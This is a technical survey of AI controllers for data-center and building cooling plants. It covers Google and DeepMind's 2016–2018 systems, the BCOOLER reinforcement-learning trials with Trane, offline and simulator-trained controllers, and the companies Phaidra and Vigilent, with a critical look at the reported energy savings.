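# Commercial AI control of cooling plants since Google's DeepMind deployment

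## Cooling plants and what Google changed in 2018

AI control of cooling plants uses software that learns from operating data to run the machinery that cools a data center, factory or large building. The software, called an AI controller, sets target temperatures, flows and pressures for the existing machinery, a job that fixed rules and the plant's staff used to share. In August 2018 Google announced that an AI controller was doing this job in several of its data centers without a person approving each change. Google had developed it with DeepMind, a London AI laboratory under the same owner. Other companies now sell such controllers, including Phaidra, a startup that grew out of the Google project; Vigilent, a specialist firm; and established manufacturers of building controls.

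The incentive for using AI to control cooling plants is to save electricity. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) puts space cooling at around 10% of the world's electricity demand.

### From the server to the outside air

Almost all the power that a server draws turns into heat. Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, describe the usual way of getting rid of it. Racks of servers stand in rows, with cold and hot aisles alternating between them. Air enters the servers from a cold aisle and comes out into a hot one, where a barrier keeps it from mixing back. An air handler, a unit with a large fan and a coil of cold-water pipe, draws in the hot air, blows it across the coil and returns it to the cold aisle. The heat is now in the water. (In the densest new racks a liquid takes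 the heat straight off the chip, but that heat has to leave the building too.)

The warmed water flows back to a chiller, an industrial-scale refrigerator. Its compressor drives a refrigerant that moves heat from this chilled water into a separate loop, the condenser water. Pumps send the condenser water outdoors to a cooling tower, where fans pull air through it. A little of the water evaporates and carries the heat into the atmosphere. The wet-bulb temperature, which combines the air's warmth and humidity, limits how cold the tower can get the water. When it is low enough, some plants can cool the water with the compressors off. The chillers, towers, pumps and valves together make up the chiller plant. Peter Pellerzi, an electrical engineer at Google, recalled in the company's early 2025 podcast episode *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi* that the chilled-water pipe at one of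 the larger sites was 42 inches across.

Chillers draw more power than anything else in a cooling plant, as Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022) note in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers measure cooling in tons, where one ton removes about 3.5 kW of heat. They measure a plant's efficiency in kW/ton, the electric power it uses for each ton of cooling, so a lower figure is better.

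### The layers of control

At the lowest level of the control system, a local controller holds one quantity at a target value, called the setpoint, as a thermostat does. A chiller with a setpoint of 45°F adjusts itself until its water leaves at 45°F. An air handler opens its water valve until the air leaving it is cold enough. None of these controllers takes account of the rest of the plant, and Lazic and colleagues point out that air handlers controlled this way can settle into a state where some do very little cooling and others run at full capacity to compensate.

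In most plants, a set of fixed rules called the sequence of operations determines the setpoints and which machines run. Engineers program these rules into the building management system (BMS), the on-site system that reads the sensors and controls the equipment. A rule might start a second chiller once the load passes a threshold. The operators who run the plant day to day watch the results and make manual adjustments when they see a need.

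It is hard to write rules that come close to the best settings. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Phaidra's Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, the engineer at the center of Google's project, gave a toy example in which ten pumps with ten possible speeds each allow ten billion combinations. The best combination changes with the weather and the load. It also changes as pipes corrode and dirt builds up on the heat exchangers, while the rules stay as programmed.

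The temperature of the condenser water is a good example. Colder condenser water makes the chiller's job easier, since the chiller then pushes heat into a cooler place. But the tower's fans have to work harder to produce it. Schwedler (1998), an engineer at the equipment manufacturer Trane, did the sums for a 1,000-ton chiller and one cooling tower in the climate of Long Beach, California, using the manufacturers' own selection software:

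| Cooling load | Fans at full speed: chiller + tower | Total | Fans at half speed: chiller + tower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 544 + 64 kW | 608 kW | 639 + 9 kW | 648 kW |
| 80% | 389 + 64 kW | 453 kW | 444 + 9 kW | 453 kW |
| 50% | 230 + 64 kW | 294 kW | 252 + 9 kW | 261 kW |

Running the tower fans at full speed uses an extra 55 kW at any load. At full load, this saves 95 kW at the chiller, so it is worth doing. At half load, it saves only 22 kW, so the fans should run slower. At 80% load, the choice makes no difference. These results apply only to one two-fan tower. With a three-fan tower in the climate of Kansas City, Schwedler found half speed better at every load.

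Rules tend to handle setpoints coarsely. Luo and colleagues studied a plant where the sequence of operations kept the condenser-water setpoint constant. An AI controller in the same plant chose lower setpoints on average, and under similar weather and load, lower setpoints were associated with lower power use by the whole plant.

### Google's first system gave advice

Gao's job at Google was to help design its data centers and then to run them efficiently. He began the machine-learning work under a Google custom that lets staff spend some of their time outside their official role (Kava, 2014, *Better data centers through machine learning*). *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization* (Gao, 2014) described a neural network that predicted a data center's power usage effectiveness (PUE) with an error of about 0.4%. PUE is the total energy a data center uses divided by the energy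 its computing equipment uses, so a PUE of 1 would mean no energy went to overhead such as cooling and electrical losses. Gao reported that Google's PUE fell from 1.21 in 2008 to 1.12 in 2013.

In 2016, after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, Gao emailed Mustafa Suleyman at DeepMind and proposed treating the data center as another game, with PUE as the score and the plant's controls as the moves. DeepMind engineers joined the work, including Veda Panneershelvam, who had helped build AlphaGo.

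*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how the team used records that thousands of sensors had already collected to train an ensemble of neural networks (several networks that predict the same thing) to forecast average future PUE. Two more ensembles forecast temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the team could check that a recommendation would not push the plant past its limits. The system recommended settings, and a person decided whether to apply them. Gao told Sequoia Capital that he and the operators at a site in Iowa looked at the recommendations and concluded that the software had learned the wrong thing, but that energy use dropped when they tried the settings anyway.

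Evans and Gao reported a 40% cut in the energy used for cooling. They wrote "up to 40 percent" near the top of their post and "consistently" further down, which are different claims. Their graph covers one day of testing at one live data center. PUE falls when the team switches the recommendations on and rises again when it switches them off. This is good evidence that the system had an effect, but much weaker evidence of how much it would save over a year.

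The 40% also refers to cooling energy alone. Evans and Gao equated it with a 15% cut in PUE overhead, which implies that cooling made up about three-eighths of the overhead. At Google's 2013 PUE of 1.12, for example, a 15% cut would reduce the overhead from 0.12 to about 0.10, lowering the data center's total energy use by about 1.6%. Data Centre Magazine (2026) instead reported a 15% improvement in PUE as a whole, which would reduce 1.12 to 0.95, below the minimum possible PUE of 1. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) still describes the 40% figure as the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that published savings are not always comparable.

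### Direct control

Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that operators had learned some new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but that applying its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Gao told Sequoia Capital that the operators were tired of checking their email every 15 minutes for the next set of instructions.

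The engineers had not thought of spreading the load across more machines either, Gao said in Trellis' *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI* (2018). They also had not thought of reducing the flow of water that draws heat out of the cooling system, since the conventional approach was to increase it. Schwedler's tower suggests why running more machines can use less power. Its fans took 64 kW at full speed and 9 kW at half speed. Two fans at half speed move roughly as much air as one at full speed, so they would do the same work with less than a third of the power.

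The operators asked whether Google could get the same savings without anyone entering the settings by hand. The team first had to show that software in the cloud could control heavy plant equipment, which to Gao's knowledge nobody had done. Gao told Sequoia Capital that he and Panneershelvam were standing in a 90-megawatt data center when a code change from Panneershelvam's laptop started a chiller the size of a bus next to them.

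Google then moved to closed-loop control, in which the software's settings take effect without a person approving each one. This seems to have begun well before the announcement, since Google's graph of its performance starts in September 2017. Gamble and Gao describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes. The software takes a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The software then looks for the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that meets every constraint, meaning every limit on a setting or on a resulting temperature, pressure or flow. It sends that combination to the data center, where the local control system checks and applies it.

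The controller could probably adjust fairly few settings. Lazic and colleagues, who also worked at Google, wrote that DeepMind had shown savings by adjusting the temperature of the water leaving the cooling tower and the setpoints for injecting chilled water. Luo and colleagues write that their later controller added other decisions, including the number of chillers and pumps.

### The eight safety mechanisms

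Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms meant to keep the system within bounds. Uncertainty estimation comes first in each cycle. The software calculates its confidence in each of the billions of possible actions and drops those with low confidence. In two-layer verification, which comes next, the software checks its choice against constraints that the operators have defined, and the local control system then checks the instructions against its own constraints, so an error in the cloud should not be enough to take the plant outside its limits. The list also includes constant communication between the cloud and the site. Gamble and Gao do not explain what happens when the link drops, though handing the plant back to its local rules would be the obvious answer.

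The remaining mechanisms are for when something still goes wrong. The system continuously monitors itself for breaches of the safety constraints. If it finds one, it automatically switches to a neutral state, making the transition smoothly so that equipment settings do not change abruptly. The old rules and heuristics remain as a backup for when the plant leaves AI control. An operator can take the plant out of AI control at any time, and the operator's decisions override the software's.

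Only one of the eight, uncertainty estimation, has much to do with machine learning. The rest would suit any controller that operates a plant remotely.

### What it saved, and what the operators noticed

Gamble and Gao report that kW/ton was 12% better than the baseline from before AI control when direct control began, and around 30% better nine months later. They give no absolute figures. For scale, Schwedler's chiller and tower at full load use 608 kW to deliver 1,000 tons, or 0.61 kW/ton, and a 30% improvement would bring that to 0.43.

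Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to more training data, which grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million over roughly the same months. They may well be right, but a single rising curve can't separate the effect of more data from the effects of everything else that changed. Luo and colleagues saw their controller improve during a trial and offered several possible reasons, including software fixes and autumn weather that left more room for savings.

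The 30% is also hard to compare with the 40% from 2016, which used a different unit and baseline. A lower number would be unsurprising, though, because Google had deliberately restricted the controller to a narrow operating range. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this sacrificed some energy savings for safety and reliability, and they planned to widen the limits as the technology matured.

Dan Fuenffinger, a Google operator who had worked extensively with the system, was struck by how it used winter conditions to produce colder water than normal, which cut the energy needed for cooling. "Rules don't get better over time, but AI does," Fuenffinger said. In the Google podcast, Pellerzi described being puzzled when the software would start to turn a chiller down for no apparent reason. The software had taken account of the weather forecast for two hours ahead, and a little later it would raise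 the fan and pump speeds slightly and get the same cooling with less power. Both accounts reached the public through Google, so they are weak evidence about operators who may have liked the system less.

### What Google has published since

In 2016 Evans and Gao promised a publication showing other companies how they had done it. The trade journal Electronics Cooling (2018) noted that much of Google's data was still unpublished.

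The detailed paper published in 2018, by Lazic and colleagues, describes a different controller, one for the air handlers on the server floor. This controller made small random changes to fan speeds and valves for about three hours, learned a simple linear model from the results, and then recalculated its settings every 30 seconds. Existing methods typically took weeks to configure the controls of a new floor. The team also trained a model on a week of ordinary operating records, 56 times as much data. Under comparable conditions, power and water cost about 7% more with the controller that used this model than with the one trained on the random changes. The old local controllers had kept conditions so steady that the records held little information about the effects of other settings.

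The closest thing to a technical account of the 2018 system came four years later. Luo and colleagues state that their core algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centers, but they tested it outside Google, at a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. Working with Trane, they saved 9% and 13% of the chiller plants' energy. Without a direct account of Google's system, it remains unclear whether it used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by acting and measuring the results. Gao says it did, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a confirmed case unless a public primary source establishes that it used reinforcement learning.

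Google seems to have kept using the technology. Pellerzi said in the Google podcast that the company had applied AI to its cooling plants for several years. He recalled savings of 15% to 40%, but cautioned that this was not his area of expertise.

### The founding of Phaidra

When Trellis asked in 2018 about use beyond Google, Gao said the immediate focus was on refining the system and extending it to more Google sites. Phaidra says that Gao and Panneershelvam founded the company in 2019 with Katie Hoffman, who had spent more than a decade designing and deploying industrial control systems. Explaining the decision to Sequoia Capital, Gao said that DeepMind's technology would have little effect on the world until someone turned it into a product, which takes a hundred or a thousand times more work than the technology itself.

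Google was an unusually easy place to start because its data were clean, plentiful and accessible. Phaidra's customers nearly always had sensors, Gao said in the same interview, but many kept the readings for only a few months and looked at them only after something had gone wrong. Their control systems followed designs from the 1980s, and no two plants were alike. Phaidra therefore left the BMS and its rules in place and added software that sends it decisions to carry out. Gao estimated that about 90% of a plant's control logic works fine as hard-coded rules, and said nobody should want an AI to decide how fast a valve opens.

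## How a learning controller chooses settings for a chiller plant

The fullest public account of how an AI controller runs a chiller plant is Luo and colleagues' paper on tests by DeepMind, Google and Trane at two sites. Their controller, BCOOLER, left the sequence of operations in place, as Phaidra does. It sent settings to the building management system (BMS), which ran its own safety checks, changed the settings if necessary and passed them to the machines.

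### Measurements, settings and constraints

Every five minutes BCOOLER takes in 50 measurements, including temperatures, water flows and which machines are on. In reinforcement learning this snapshot is the *state*. The controller responds with an *action*, which here is a set of 12 settings. At one of the two sites they were:

| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Water temperature at each of three chillers (three settings) | 40–52°F |
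| Chillers running with their compressors on | 0–3 |
| Chillers cooling with their compressors off | 0–3 |
| Chilled-water temperature with compressors off | 42–52°F |
| Cooling towers running | 1–3 |
| Cooling tower water temperature | 40–100°F |
| Condenser-water flow | 700–5,400 gallons per minute |
| Condenser-water pumps running | 1–3 |
| Pressure difference in the chilled-water loop | 12.5–20 psi |
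| Chilled-water pumps running | 1–3 |

Each five-minute step ends with a *reward*, a number that scores the action. Luo and colleagues used the chiller plant's energy use with a minus sign in front. A plant that draws 400 kW for five minutes uses about 33 kWh, so its reward is −33. At 300 kW the reward is −25, which is better. The aim is to find the *policy*, meaning the way of turning states into actions, with the highest expected total reward:

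E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and the lower it is, the less later rewards count. Luo and colleagues set γ to 1, so that all rewards count equally, and stopped counting after 15 minutes, partly because facility managers find a fixed period easier to understand than a discount. The best action is then the one with the lowest average power over the next 15 minutes.

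The policy must also satisfy two kinds of constraint. An action constraint limits a setting directly, for example by keeping one chiller's setpoint at or below 42°F. The software can guarantee that these constraints are met by choosing only settings within the limits. An observation constraint limits a later sensor reading, for example by requiring the supply water to stay at or below 45°F. Because that reading also depends on the weather and the building, the software can only predict whether it will stay within the limit.

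### How BCOOLER picks one action

An ensemble of ten neural networks makes the predictions. The networks have the same structure, but each starts from different random weights and receives the training data in a different order. Each takes the 50 measurements and the 12 settings of a possible action as input. It predicts the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 highest or lowest readings for the same period that are used to check the observation constraints. The ten networks' predictions tend to be close together when the training data contain many similar cases and spread out when they contain few, so their standard deviation is a rough measure of uncertainty.

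BCOOLER has about a minute to choose settings. Even with only four values for each continuous setting, there would be about 10 million combinations, too many to evaluate in that time. The software builds combinations one setting at a time and drops values that break an action constraint before it moves to the next. It samples most values close to the current ones, for fine adjustments, and a few further away. This leaves about 100,000 candidates for the networks to evaluate.

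For each candidate, let E be the mean of the ten power predictions and σE their standard deviation. Let c and σc be the same two figures for a reading with an upper limit u. The first step is to discard every candidate that does not satisfy

c + α·σc ≤ u

for all its observation constraints. The number α sets how much weight uncertainty gets, and Luo and colleagues used 1. A prediction just inside the limit is therefore acceptable only if the networks largely agree on it.

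The software then does one of two things. In 95% of cases it *exploits*, which means choosing the surviving candidate with the lowest value of

E + α·σE

In the other 5% it *explores*. It draws a candidate at random, and the probability of drawing candidate i is

exp(−β·(Eᵢ − α·σEᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(−β·(Eⱼ − α·σEⱼ))

where the sum runs over all survivors and β, set to 0.01, controls how strongly the draw favors low scores. The sign in front of the uncertainty has changed. When exploiting, uncertainty counts against a candidate, and when exploring it counts in the candidate's favor, because trying a setting that the networks disagree about produces informative data.

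An invented example with three candidates and a water limit of 46°F shows the effect:

| Candidate | Predicted power | Predicted water temperature | Limit check | Exploiting score | Exploring score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 410 ± 10 kW | 45.5 ± 0.8°F | 46.3°F: rejected | – | – |
| B | 425 ± 5 kW | 45.0 ± 0.5°F | 45.5°F: kept | 430 | 420 |
| C | 420 ± 20 kW | 44.8 ± 0.4°F | 45.2°F: kept | 440 | 400 |

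A has the lowest predicted power, and its predicted temperature is below the limit, but the networks' temperature predictions differ too much for A to pass the limit check. When the controller exploits, it chooses B over C, even though C's predicted power is lower, because the prediction for B is more certain. When it explores, C has the better score, but with the scores in kilowatts and β at 0.01, the software would draw C only about 55% of the time and B about 45%. With 100,000 candidates instead of three, exploring at this β is close to drawing at random from the actions that passed the limit check.

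A day has 288 five-minute steps, so BCOOLER explores about 14 times a day. It retrains its networks every day on the latest data and uses the updated predictions to choose settings the next day.

Networks that predict 15 minutes ahead are poorly suited to deciding how many chillers to run. To protect the chillers, a constraint stopped them from switching on and off more than once every two hours, so the controller could turn one off only if the others could clearly carry the load for that long. The right number also depends heavily on load. In the plant's data, two chillers used more power than one at around 200 tons but less at 800 tons. Luo and colleagues set the number with their own rules, based on engineering knowledge and the plant's records, and the networks chose everything else. Some of BCOOLER's savings may therefore have come from better rules rather than from learning. The tests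 were too short for the team to measure what each contributed.

### The two live tests

The university's chiller plant cooled several campus buildings, and the commercial building held a shopping center, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each test lasted three months, as the weather turned from warm to cool.

Weather and load strongly affect a chiller plant's energy use, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. Instead, BCOOLER and the existing sequence of operations ran on alternate days, which gave both similar weather and a mix of weekdays and weekends. The team excluded the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's settings still affected the plant. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load, compared the two controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time the plant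 spent in each group. For example, if the saving were 15% in cool, lightly loaded hours and 5% in hot, busy ones, and the plant spent 60% of its time in the first group and the rest in the second, the overall saving would be 11%.

The savings of 9% and 13% come from this comparison. BCOOLER stayed within the observation constraints most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did.

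Because the test alternated controllers by day, it provides much better evidence than Google's single day of switching in 2016. The existing rules were also a fairly strong baseline. Trane had tuned them while preparing the buildings for the tests, so Luo and colleagues expect the controller to save more in an average plant. However, the timing may have increased the saving, because BCOOLER saved more when the weather was cool and the load was low. In hot weather and at high load, the machines run near full capacity, which leaves fewer settings to choose from. A three-month test that runs into autumn can't establish the saving over a whole year. The companies that built the controller also ran the tests and analyzed the results.

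The team found one source of savings that a rule probably wouldn't have covered. Chillers hold their setpoint using their own temperature sensors, but the 45°F limit applied to a different sensor, in the pipe that all the chillers feed. These sensors should read about the same. At times a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher, so a chiller with a setpoint of 45°F was producing 43°F water, colder than necessary. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F and got 45°F in the pipe. Nobody had told it about the faulty calibration, but it learned from the data how the setpoint related to the pipe temperature.

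### Records that hardly vary

Before the tests, the team had somewhat less than a year of records from plants under rule-based control. The rules were fixed, and many settings had stayed the same throughout. The networks could predict energy use well from the weather and load alone, and their predictions hardly depended on the settings. This made them useless for control, because their predictions could not be used to choose between candidate settings.

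Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal the problem, so the team wrote tests for it. In one test, they took a moment when the chillers were set to 42°F, moved the setpoint up or down by half a degree, and compared the predicted change in energy with what engineers would expect. The team collected a few dozen such relationships from experts and the plant's data. They then decided whether to deploy each new version mainly by its average score on these tests.

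The team made several changes to get the networks to pass. They cut the measurements from 176 to 50, keeping those that mattered and were unlikely to hide the effects of the settings. They also used different inputs for different predictions, since water flow depends on a pump setting and a few nearby readings, while energy use depends on nearly everything. The team accepted these changes even though they sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error.

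Even then the networks did not learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use, although those pumps draw a lot of power. The team therefore stopped training on records from rule-based control, though there were about ten times as many of them, and used only data from periods when BCOOLER was in control. Lazic and colleagues similarly found that, on Google's server floors, data from three hours of random changes were more useful than data from a week of ordinary operation. But a plant yields only about 300 records a day, and facility managers expected the new controller to perform as well as the rules within a few weeks.

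The data also go out of date. A chiller loses capacity over months or years as it gets dirty, and then a cleaning restores its efficiency at once. Temperature sensors drift gradually too, and their readings jump when somebody recalibrates them. Several times during the tests, engineers changed the software that turned BCOOLER's settings into commands for the equipment. Each of these changes alters the relationships that the networks have learned. The team also found sensors stuck on one value, physically impossible readings, and constants in the constraints that used different units from the sensors. Their checklist of faults from the first site made the second site much quicker to prepare.

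### Writing down the limits

Before BCOOLER could run, it needed a complete list of what it must not do. The final list had 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints. Facility managers can easily tell when something is wrong with a plant, but they had never needed to list every possible wrong situation in advance, let alone as inequalities. Luo and colleagues describe compiling the list as slow and prone to error.

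Some of the limits were complicated. One had this form:

t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)/(h₂ − l₂) × (o₁ − l₂))))

Here t₁ is a measured temperature, and the other letters stand for either measurements or values that the facility manager had chosen and might change. The formula looks like a limit on water temperature that gets stricter as the weather gets warmer. Suppose o₁ is the outdoor temperature, l₂ and h₂ are 60°F and 80°F, l₁ and h₁ are 48°F and 42°F, and h₃ is 50°F. The water could then be as warm as 50°F on a 60°F day, 48°F on a 70°F day and 45°F on an 80°F day.

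Constraints that made sense individually could also conflict. Sometimes no candidate action satisfied all of them, and the plant went back to the rule-based sequence of operations while the engineers worked out which constraints were in conflict. The team found other mistakes by comparing BCOOLER's actions with those the sequence of operations called for. Several times, the sequence had called for an action that BCOOLER would also have chosen if its constraints had allowed it. The engineers and Trane then loosened those constraints.

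Both methods find limits that are too strict, but neither would find a missing one. The plant depended on the BMS's own checks, and on people noticing something they didn't like, to catch missing limits.

A common alternative to firm limits is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation, so that the software can weigh a slightly high temperature against the energy saved. Luo and colleagues decided against this because they would have needed to know how many kilowatt-hours a degree of excess temperature was worth, and they found it very hard to get such figures. The managers could tolerate small violations of the observation constraints but could not say how much energy saving would justify them.

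### Learning from logged data alone

BCOOLER learned mostly from its own experiments on a working plant, which many data center companies would not allow. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller designed to avoid such experiments by learning from records of past operation before it takes over the equipment. The research came from Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the company Global Data Solutions, which also helped fund it.

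It controls air handlers, not a chiller plant. The test site was a commercial data center in China, where two server rooms ran a large video-sharing website. One room had 11 air handlers and the other 10. The controller set the fan speed and valve opening of each one, so in the larger room an action had 22 numbers. Its reward does use penalties:

r = r₀ − β₁Σf³ − β₂Σln(1 + exp(T − ρ)) − β₃Σo − β₄Σln(1 + exp(L − ρ′))

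The first sum adds the cubes of the fan speeds f, because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, so a fan that runs 10% slower uses about 27% less power. The third sum adds the valve openings o, because wider openings let through more cold water, which means more work elsewhere. T is the temperature at each sensor in the cold aisles, L is the temperature of the air leaving each air handler, and ρ and ρ′ are their limits. The logarithm makes the penalty grow smoothly. With temperatures in degrees, the penalty is about 0.05 at three degrees below the limit, 0.7 at the limit and 3 at three degrees above it. The constant r₀ just keeps the total positive.

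Zhan and colleagues chose the weights β₁ to β₄ to make the terms about the same size in the historical data, without asking anyone how heavily to penalize a degree of excess temperature. On a small test installation, they then made the penalty for cold aisles being too warm five and ten times as large, and neither the temperatures nor the energy use changed much.

The records covered 20 months in one room (about 180,000 samples) and 15 months in the other (about 140,000). As at the Trane sites, they came from conventional controllers, so they covered a narrow range of settings. The researchers used two methods to get more out of the data. First, they built knowledge of the room into the model, which represents the sensors and air handlers as a network and links those close enough to affect each other. The model also learns to predict forwards and backwards in time, and training penalizes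 it when the two predictions do not cancel out. This rules out many patterns that would fit the records by chance. Second, training rewards a policy for high predicted value but penalizes settings far from those in the records, so the controller improves on past practice while staying close to it.

The data center company let the researchers start with four air handlers in each room. It later allowed six and finally all of them. The live experiments ran for over 2,000 hours during 2024, and no cold aisle went above its limit of 25°C. Efficiency here means the energy used by the air handlers as a share of the energy used by the servers:

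| | Conventional control (May) | Four air handlers (May) | Six (September) | All (October–November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 4.3–4.4% | 3.6–3.7% | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| Room B | 6.0% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 4.9% |

The paper's headline energy savings of 14% to 21% "in the DC cooling system" leave out the chillers, towers and pumps. The air handlers drew about 5 kW less in Room A and about 7 kW less in Room B, in rooms whose servers drew around 600 kW. The largest savings also come from comparing days in autumn with days in May. The server loads were similar, but other conditions may not have been. A better comparison covers two consecutive fortnights in June and July, when four air handlers in Room B ran first under the learned policy and then under the conventional controllers. The learned policy used less energy at every level of server load.

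The controller saved energy mainly by slowing the fans and opening the water valves a little wider, which could have moved some of the work to the chiller plant. Zhan and colleagues checked for this by comparing conditions just before and after the controller took over each room. The chilled-water pump speed and incoming water temperature hardly changed. This suggests that little of the work moved to the plant, though measuring the chillers' power directly would have been stronger evidence.

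Zhan and colleagues succeeded with the kind of data that Luo and colleagues threw away. Luo and colleagues had less than a year of records, in which many setpoints never moved. Zhan and colleagues had more data, and conventional air-handler controllers do adjust their valves as temperatures change, even if some fans ran at nearly constant speed for long periods. The added information about the room's layout probably helped too. However, a controller that stays close to past practice can't discover a very different way of running the plant. It also adapts to changes in the plant only when someone collects new records and retrains it, which the researchers suggest doing every few months.

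### Training in a simulator

A controller can try any setting in a simulator without risk. Meta has used one since 2021 to train a controller for data centers that cool their servers with outside air, and described its method in 2024. These buildings have no chiller plant in the usual sense. Fans push outdoor air through filters, then through a mist of water in hot or dry weather, and down into the server hall. Conditions can range from 65°F to 85°F and from 13% to 80% relative humidity.

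Meta's controller chooses a single setpoint, the amount of air to supply. A formula previously calculated this from a few inputs, such as the servers' power draw and the cold-aisle temperature. Supplying less air saves fan power and, in hot or dry weather, water. But with too little air, heat from the hot aisle leaks back into the cold aisle.

The simulator is a physics-based model of the building, including its geometry, materials, equipment and control rules. Training starts from a real situation in the historical records. The software tries different airflows in the simulator, which calculates the resulting temperatures, pressures and energy use. The software then keeps the airflows with the best reward and trains a neural network to choose similar ones. Engineers can also simulate weather that a site has never had, so the network trains on rare conditions too. The method also works for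 a new data center with no records.

In a pilot at one of its data center regions, Meta let the controller set the airflow directly. Over a couple of years, the controller cut the supply fans' energy use by 20% on average and water use by 4%, and Meta began extending it to its other existing data centers.

Zhan and colleagues argue that a good simulator is expensive to build and calibrate, that it still differs from the real room, and that controllers trained in simulation have hardly ever worked in practice. Meta's pilot is a counterexample, but a fairly easy case because it had one setpoint, a wide range of acceptable temperatures and an owner who knows the building in detail. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator for their plants, whose controllers had to coordinate a dozen settings. They saw simulation as a promising next step. Chervonyi and colleagues, from the same group, published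 a cooling-plant simulator in the same year.

Controllers for liquid-cooled servers may depend more on simulation, since there are fewer years of records to learn from. *LC-Opt* (2025) provides a simulated liquid-cooling system for training them and proposes three steps to follow. The controller would first run a small physical test installation. It would then run in "shadow mode" at a real data center, where engineers would log its decisions without applying them and compare them with the existing system's. Finally, it would control a less critical part of the plant under supervision. All three steps were still plans when the paper came out in November 2025. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that evidence from real deployments has not kept up with the sophistication of the algorithms.

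### Does Google's controller count as reinforcement learning?

When Gamble and Gao announced Google's cooling system, they described a cycle of prediction and search that could equally be reinforcement learning or *model-predictive control*. In the latter, an older method, a controller uses a model of the plant to predict the results of different settings, applies the best one and repeats the calculation. Gamble and Gao never used the term "reinforcement learning" in the announcement, but people often cite Google's data centers as a leading example of it in industry. Electronics Cooling wrote in 2018 that the cooling algorithm was based on reinforcement learning, and Gao has said the same.

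The distinction between model-predictive control and reinforcement learning is vague, even among specialists. Google's other controller, for air handlers, has been classified as both. Lazic and colleagues put "model-predictive control" in their paper's title but called the work an application of reinforcement learning in its abstract. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) discusses it as reinforcement learning, while Zhan and colleagues class it as model-predictive control. Luo and colleagues distinguish the two by saying that model-predictive control needs a detailed physical model of each building. By that standard, the air-handler controller counts as reinforcement learning, since it learned its model from a few hours of data.

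BCOOLER would be hard to classify from a single five-minute cycle. Its networks learn by ordinary regression, adjusting their predictions to match what the sensors recorded over the following 15 minutes. It then chooses the candidate with the best prediction, as a predictive controller does. The case for calling it reinforcement learning is that, over many days, it deliberately tries uncertain actions, learns from the results and changes its behavior accordingly.

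Google's system may also have explored. The best evidence is that Luo and colleagues report that their core algorithm is similar to Google's, and their summary of that core includes both the learned predictions and the balance between exploiting and exploring. They list several additions for commercial buildings, such as the rules for chillers and the method of narrowing down the candidates, but exploration is not among them. Google's training data also grew while its controller was running, which is consistent with exploration.

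In describing Google's system, Gamble and Gao mention dropping low-confidence actions but not deliberately trying uncertain ones, though that would have been sensitive to disclose about a working data center. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* classifies the Trane tests as reinforcement learning but does not apply that label to Google's data centers. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* likewise lists the neural models that tune cooling setpoints at the largest data center companies under predictive modelling, separately from reinforcement learning.

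The survey's requirement for a public primary source is strict but reasonable. Even so, Google's controller probably used reinforcement learning in the same sense as BCOOLER. It is unconfirmed whether, or how often, the controller explored on a live data center.

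## Vigilent and the building-controls manufacturers

Learning software was running air handlers commercially about a decade before Google announced direct AI control of its cooling plants. In 2004, Cliff Federspiel, an engineer who had worked at Johnson Controls and the University of California, Berkeley, launched the company now called Vigilent, according to IoT Practitioner's *Dynamic Machine Learning and Prescriptive Analytics Have Already Saved 1 Billion kWh*. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Novel Data Center Cooling and Control Save Energy and Optimize Utility* gives 2007 as the year the company's product went on sale.

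Air handlers were a promising place to start because many data centers run far more of them than they need. Bell and Federspiel (2009), in *Demonstration of Datacenter Automation Software and Hardware (DASH)*, describe a data center at California's Franchise Tax Board, the state's tax agency, where the servers drew 143 kW and the 12 air handlers could remove 840 kW of heat. One reason for the excess is that an air handler usually measures the temperature of the air returning from the servers, not the air entering them. To make sure the hottest server stays cool enough, operators lower the temperature setting on every unit, which leaves most of the room too cold. Neighboring units can also work against each other, with one humidifying the air while the next dehumidifies it.

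### Mapping which unit cools which racks

Vigilent starts by measuring the air as it enters the servers. Installers fix wireless sensors near the top and bottom of selected racks, and the readings reach the control software once a minute. Not every rack needs sensors. The largest of the eight installations that Federspiel and Evers (2011) describe in *Federspiel Controls (now Vigilent) and State of California Department of General Services* had 495 sensors for 1,010 racks.

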